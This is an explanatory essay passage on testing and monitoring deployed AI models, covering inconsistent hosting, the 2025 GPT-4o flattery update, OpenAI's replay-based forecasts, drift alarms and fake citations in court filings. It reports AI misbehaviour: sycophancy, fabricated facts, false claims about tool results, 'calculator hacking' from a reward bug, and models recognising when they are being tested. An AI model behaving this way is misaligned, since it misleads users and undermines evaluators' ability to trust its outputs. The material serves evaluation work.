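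Some developers publish their models' weights, and other companies then run the models for customers. The developer's test results may not apply to these copies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how customers can check. They collect answers to the same prompts from the host and from a reference copy of the model, then count how many tokens match, position by position, in each pair of answers. If answers from the same source match more closely than answers from different sources, by more than chance would explain, the host is running a different system from the reference copy.

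In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would account for one or two. Some of the 11 were further from the original than a different model would have been. A difference does not prove that the answers were worse, because a host might only have added a hidden watermark to the text. But Meta's published scores came from tests of a different system than the one those hosts' customers were using.

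Epoch AI, a research group, ran several open models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, and found that every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts returned empty replies or cut them off early. One host never received the correct setting for reasoning effort, so low, medium and high effort all scored the same. Epoch counted technical errors as wrong answers, which makes some hosts look more prone to falsehood than they are, because an empty reply contains no false claim. Agents' scores also depend on the surrounding software. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the program that operates the agent changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

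The developers of the Kimi models found that many of the strange scores people reported came from wrong sampler settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the tests they now publish for hosts. The tests first check that the host enforces the right settings. They then use image questions to check the preprocessing, and long maths answers to expose faults in memory handling and precision that short answers would hide. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. For OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which use an unusual number format, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* points hosts to working code they can compare with their own. The programmer Simon Willison has called for standard test suites of this kind, and notes that they would be easy to write if models always gave the same output for the same input.

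### An update that was served as tested

A release can be bad even when the fifth premise holds. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

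Here the weights themselves had changed, and users got the model that OpenAI had tested. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the basis of the evaluation results and the user test.

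The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update included, among other changes, a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also relied on ratings, along with preferences between replies and patterns of use. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that counts those ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the new signal and the other changes together weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

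The first premise did not hold in this case because the score did not count the failure. Praising a poor poem may not be a false output, but agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is, and it is a confident one if the model agrees without reservation. OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress over time rather than to block releases. It now says that hallucination, deception and similar problems can block a release.

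### Is the network at fault?

In the example about Australia, the network worked correctly and the sampler caused the error. The compiler error was an ordinary software bug. Arguably, such incidents are not evidence against neural networks, and a developer who measured a 3% error rate had measured the network correctly. That distinction doesn't help someone who has just read that the capital is Sydney, but it is useful to testers, because checking for a broken sampler takes much less work than looking for a gap in a network's knowledge.

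Testing what a network knows requires questions with right answers, but engineers can test the software that runs it by checking that it behaves like a version they trust, which is Zinkevich's check again. They can use any input for this, including millions that nobody has labelled. They can also test one part at a time. If they feed the four city probabilities straight into the sampler, a working sampler will miss Canberra three times in a row only about once in 1,000 tries, so a few draws are enough to expose the fault. Comparing the network's probabilities on two machines would not have exposed it, because the word disappeared after the network had calculated them. Testing the sampler at a batch size that did not trigger the fault would also have missed it.

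The failures caused by the length limit and the lower effort setting are harder to classify as network or software failures. The code worked as intended and the weights were the ones developers had tested, but the answers got worse because of how the network responds to an instruction or to less time for reasoning. Nobody could have predicted a 3% drop by reading the prompt. Developers also couldn't compare the new output with that of a trusted version, because the change was meant to alter the output. Developers therefore have to treat the prompt and settings as part of the model and rerun the full evaluation whenever they change them. Anthropic now does this for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

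Testing every combination takes a lot of work because the options multiply. Three kinds of chip, three effort settings, two groups of servers and two system prompts make 36 different systems from one set of weights. Developers can save work by using quick comparisons to check the chips and servers, which are meant to make no difference, and running the full evaluation only on the six combinations of effort setting and system prompt.

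## How failures are forecast, watched for and found after release

Developers who rerun the full evaluation after every change of prompt or settings still have to choose the questions. They can reduce the guesswork by taking them from past use, as OpenAI now does to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. After release, developers use several kinds of monitoring, but users and outsiders are often the first to notice a false output.

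### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setup as close as possible to the real service.
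3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. For each known kind, fix the instructions for a grading model and count the replies it flags. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to invented tool results. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the actual rates, and applied the method to the earlier models in retrospect.

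The simulation's forecasts were compared with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of past messages that had led models to misbehave, for nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, for which the prompts had produced no failures with any model and so predicted no change. The gap was narrower across all 27 cases, with the simulation correct in 20 (74%) and the challenging prompts in 16 (59%).

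OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

A much simpler forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. When a rate barely changes, the old rate is already a close forecast, and the simulation adds errors of its own.

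The table shows four of the categories closest to confident false outputs, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| False claims about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tool results would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common.

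These few categories largely decided the overall comparison. The researchers scored each forecast with cross-entropy, the loss described earlier for training classifiers. If p is the forecast rate and r is the rate in use, the loss per reply is

−r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

The simulation's loss was higher than the old rate's by 0.0010 for fabricated facts and by 0.00065 over all 20 categories. The simulation would have had the lower overall loss if fabricated facts were excluded, but excluding false claims about tools would have widened the gap to 0.0016. The researchers had also at first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. They corrected the figure after seeing the results.

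The grader counts a statement as a "fabricated fact" only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. A wrong date is not counted if nothing in the reasoning indicates that it is wrong, so 322 per 100,000 is not GPT-5.4's rate of false statements.

### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched the web, so the user may think the answer has a source. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced it to a bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool during training, according to an explanation quoted by the forum commenter Jayjader. When Williams and colleagues retrospectively simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their audit detected the behaviour, so the method could have warned OpenAI in advance. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and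 the fault was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Either the conversations had changed since GPT-5.2 or the simulated service differed from the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations with users. The model and the conversations then matched real use, so any large difference in the rates had to come from the simulated service.

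Most of the largest errors arose because the setup used for the forecast differed from the real service, which violated the fifth premise, that the system served is the system tested. If the setup had matched the service perfectly, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from that used to serve users, and they have since corrected this.

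OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

### Tests that look like tests

Another advantage of replayed conversations over ordinary tests is that models can seldom tell them from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. Across six groups of ordinary tests, it classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In its written reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it misjudged, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

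These figures show what the model can recognise when asked. Its unprompted reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 27% of one group of tests designed to reveal scheming.

Researchers outside OpenAI have no access to its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat picked the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time, which is above chance but weak support for a decision to release.

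### Canary releases and trial runs

A canary release tests the real service with real users, so it can catch faults that a simulation misses. Its main limit is the small number of replies it covers. Suppose that OpenAI had first given GPT-5.4 to a group of users who received 10,000 replies. We would expect about one case of calculator hacking at GPT-5.2's rate and between three and four at GPT-5.4's. But the higher rate would produce one case or none about 13% of the time, and the lower rate would produce three or more about 10% of the time, so the engineers could not reliably tell the two apart. With 100,000 replies, the difference would be clear, with 11 cases expected at the lower rate and 35 at the higher. A crash on 1% of requests, by contrast, would produce about 100 error messages even in the smaller group.

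Engineers also have to measure the right thing in small trials. Such trials did not stop OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which flattered users and which they seemed to like, or the 2025 faults in how Anthropic served its models. These examples do not show how many other faults small trials stop.

In a shadow deployment, the new version runs alongside the live system and receives copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's replies. The new version's bad answers therefore don't harm users, and engineers can compare both versions on the same requests, which removes much of the noise. This works well for finding faults in image decoding, routing or arithmetic, where the replies should match. If the new version is meant to answer differently, someone still has to judge which reply is right. The trial also can't show how users would have responded to the new replies.

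Agents pose a further problem, because a simulated rerun must not resend an email or delete a file. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judging model was then given the real and simulated endings of the same session and asked to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. However, they had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might be better at identifying the real ending.

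### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares recent inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period and alerts engineers when they differ too much. If night scenes rise from 1% to 30% of the photographs that users send, a sample of 500 will contain about 150 of them instead of five, a change that is obvious without a statistical test. The alarm works without the correct answers, so it misses concept shift, where only those answers change.

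Harmless changes can also set off alarms. If engineers check 20 measures each day, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by luck, at least one false alarm will occur on 64% of days. Real use also varies more than such limits allow for. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that the typical variation while one model was in service was greater than the typical change from one model to the next. An alarm sensitive enough to detect a typical change of model would therefore also sound in ordinary weeks. The largest changes between models exceeded the largest swings within one, so an alarm could still detect those changes. Some of the swings may have come from changes to the system prompt, which the researchers could not separate from changes in use.

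An alarm also responds only to what engineers chose to measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites Pandey's study of agents, in which no standard measure detected more than two of seven kinds of failure. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five periods while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5, so an alarm on accuracy would not have gone off.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

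A detector for unfamiliar inputs checks each input before the network's answer reaches the user, whereas a drift alarm monitors many inputs together. The simplest detectors flag any input for which the network's top probability is low. Others measure how far the network's internal features for the input are from those of the training examples.

These detectors work best on inputs that look nothing like the training data. The classifier trained to report low confidence on random noise became much less confident on images of house numbers but stayed confident on the more familiar-looking pictures in CIFAR-100, so a confidence limit would have missed many of them. In one of the better results of 2026, the speech recogniser mentioned earlier wrote text for only 4.5% of noise-only files.

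When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest, only 16% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar. The people who sent the other 84% still face the inconvenience of a rejection. For patients in Thailand, a rejection by Google's system meant a second clinic visit.

A familiar input can also lead to a false answer. A question about a football match between two well-known clubs looks like thousands of others in a model's training text, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would be unlikely to flag it.

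### Referring doubtful cases to people

Developers can also have a person review the network's lowest-confidence outputs. This helps only if wrong outputs tend to have lower confidence than right ones. In the study of buried evidence described earlier, having a person review every answer with a confidence below 80 would have caught only 28% of the wrong answers that came with a confidence figure.

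Referral can work much better where the network ranks cases well. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, and two radiologists read the highest-scoring images while one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. They could see the software's assessment of the image, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from referral alone. At least one person also looked at every image, which is rarely true of a chatbot's answers.

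The result of a human review also has to reach whoever acts on the output, which did not happen at Kenwood High School.

### Fabricated citations in court

Bajaj collected 36 public incidents from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and company reports, and judged 53% to be silent, meaning that monitoring missed them and they came to light only through a complaint, an audit or a manual check, often weeks or months later. The true share could be higher, because faults that nobody notices are never recorded, or lower, because faults that an alarm stops early seldom end up in court.

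Courts are unusually good at exposing fabricated legal citations, because a cited document either exists or does not, and an opposing lawyer has a reason to check. In April 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin began collecting decisions in cases where someone had relied on material fabricated by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

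About 60% of the cases date from 2026, but the number has fallen from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of cases has fallen while use has grown, which supports Charlotin's explanation and suggests that each use has become less likely to put a fake case before a court.

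The decline may partly reflect a change in the kind of error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court's remark that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. A lawyer can discover in seconds that a case does not exist, but has to read a real judgment to discover that it does not contain a quoted sentence.

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes a High Court judgment of 29 October 2026 concerning a fabricated citation in an English prosecution. In April, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. The written record of the decision referred three times to a case called *R v J*. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS sent the record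 to the boy's lawyers on 7 October, and they found that *R v J* did not exist.

The prosecutor told the court that she had meant a real case, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers replied that this case did not contain the legal points she had drawn from it either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome, and the prosecution went ahead. Their judgment does not mention AI. The Guardian understood that the original citation came from an AI response to an internet search, while the CPS said only that the error came from legal research on the internet.

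### How readily people accept wrong output

The prosecutor and the colleague who confirmed her decision both had the training to check a citation. Expertise offers limited protection in experiments too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

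People can make fewer mistakes when an AI system's answers express doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without replies from a fictional AI search engine. When the replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Such wording can help only if the system expresses doubt when its answers are likely to be wrong, and the earlier evidence on calibration shows that systems can't be relied on to do this.

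Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs for this, such as having people make their own decision before seeing the machine's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that follows its users' preferences might remove them.

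General warnings seem weaker than either method, although the evidence is anecdotal. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that a filing cited a made-up precedent, promised not to repeat the mistake, and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". Incentives may matter more. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study in which service workers' main reason for not checking AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Axios also points out that checking can use up the time the tool saved.

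Some tools make this checking easier. Hicks describes free ones from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, that compare citations with real court records. Such a tool would have exposed *R v J* at once, but someone still had to read the judgment in *R v JTB*, a real case, to settle the dispute over it. Legal research products that look up real documents before answering can also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products, though newer versions may do better.

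England's High Court held in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that lawyers have the same duty to check research done with AI as they have to check a trainee's work or the results of an internet search.

### What incident databases can show

People often treat the number of recorded incidents as a measure of how often AI fails, but it is the product of several quantities:

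recorded cases = uses × error rate × share noticed × share recorded

Charlotin's quarterly count fell 19%, from 462 to 376. If lawyers' use of AI grew by 20% over the same period and the other shares stayed constant, the error rate fell by 32%. If judges also became less inclined to mention fake citations in their decisions, the error rate fell by less. The database doesn't show which of these happened.

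Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. In October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 (68%) of them in the United States, according to the software company Vaquill. Charlotin told Robert that coverage of the US is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there.

Counts also depend on what each database includes. Charlotin mainly lists cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, but also includes some in which AI use was alleged and not confirmed. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Lee provisionally classes 64 of the 100 entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers. This does not show that lawyers have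 a lower error rate, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI.

A third count, in Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), covers undisclosed use of AI and other problems with AI tools in court cases during 2026. In one of the 25 or more cases, a police officer asked Copilot to write the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could. That was a serious misuse, but Copilot did what the officer asked, so the case is little evidence of how often it produces falsehoods unprompted.

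Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing from both of two lists. If one list has 80 cases, another has 50 and they share 40, the second list contains half of the cases on the first. If it also contains half of all cases, the total is 100, and ten are on neither list. The method requires the lists to be independent, but these databases all rely heavily on published judgments. Lee told the Guardian that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", since many lower courts never publish their decisions. Comparing the lists would not reveal those cases.

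Even a carefully sourced entry in an incident tracker can name the wrong cause. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*. The lawyer said that no generative AI had been used to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that Axis Intelligence's tracker listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents. The entry accurately recorded the lawyer's denial, but the tracker's own rules exclude judgments that do not establish where a false citation came from. The denial does not prove that AI played no part, so the cause is best classified as "unknown".

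Broader definitions of AI failure create a similar problem. Bajaj includes the UK Post Office's Horizon scandal, in which people trusted a wrong output, as they did in the other incidents. But Horizon was conventional accounting software, so the scandal provides no evidence about neural networks.

Incident records are more useful for tracing how an error got past each check than for estimating error rates. The public AI Incident Database's entry on an earlier extradition case involving the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) rests on a single news report. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* gives the sequence of events. The CPS cited two nonexistent cases in its grounds for opposing an appeal, and a junior barrister copied them into a second document. Nobody spotted them when the court considered whether to allow the appeal to proceed. The junior barrister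 later questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did. The Law Gazette reported that the CPS accepted that generative AI may have been the immediate source, but it said the operative cause was the failure to verify the citations. A developer could not estimate an error rate from this case, but could learn from it that a citation repeated in a second document has not necessarily been checked.
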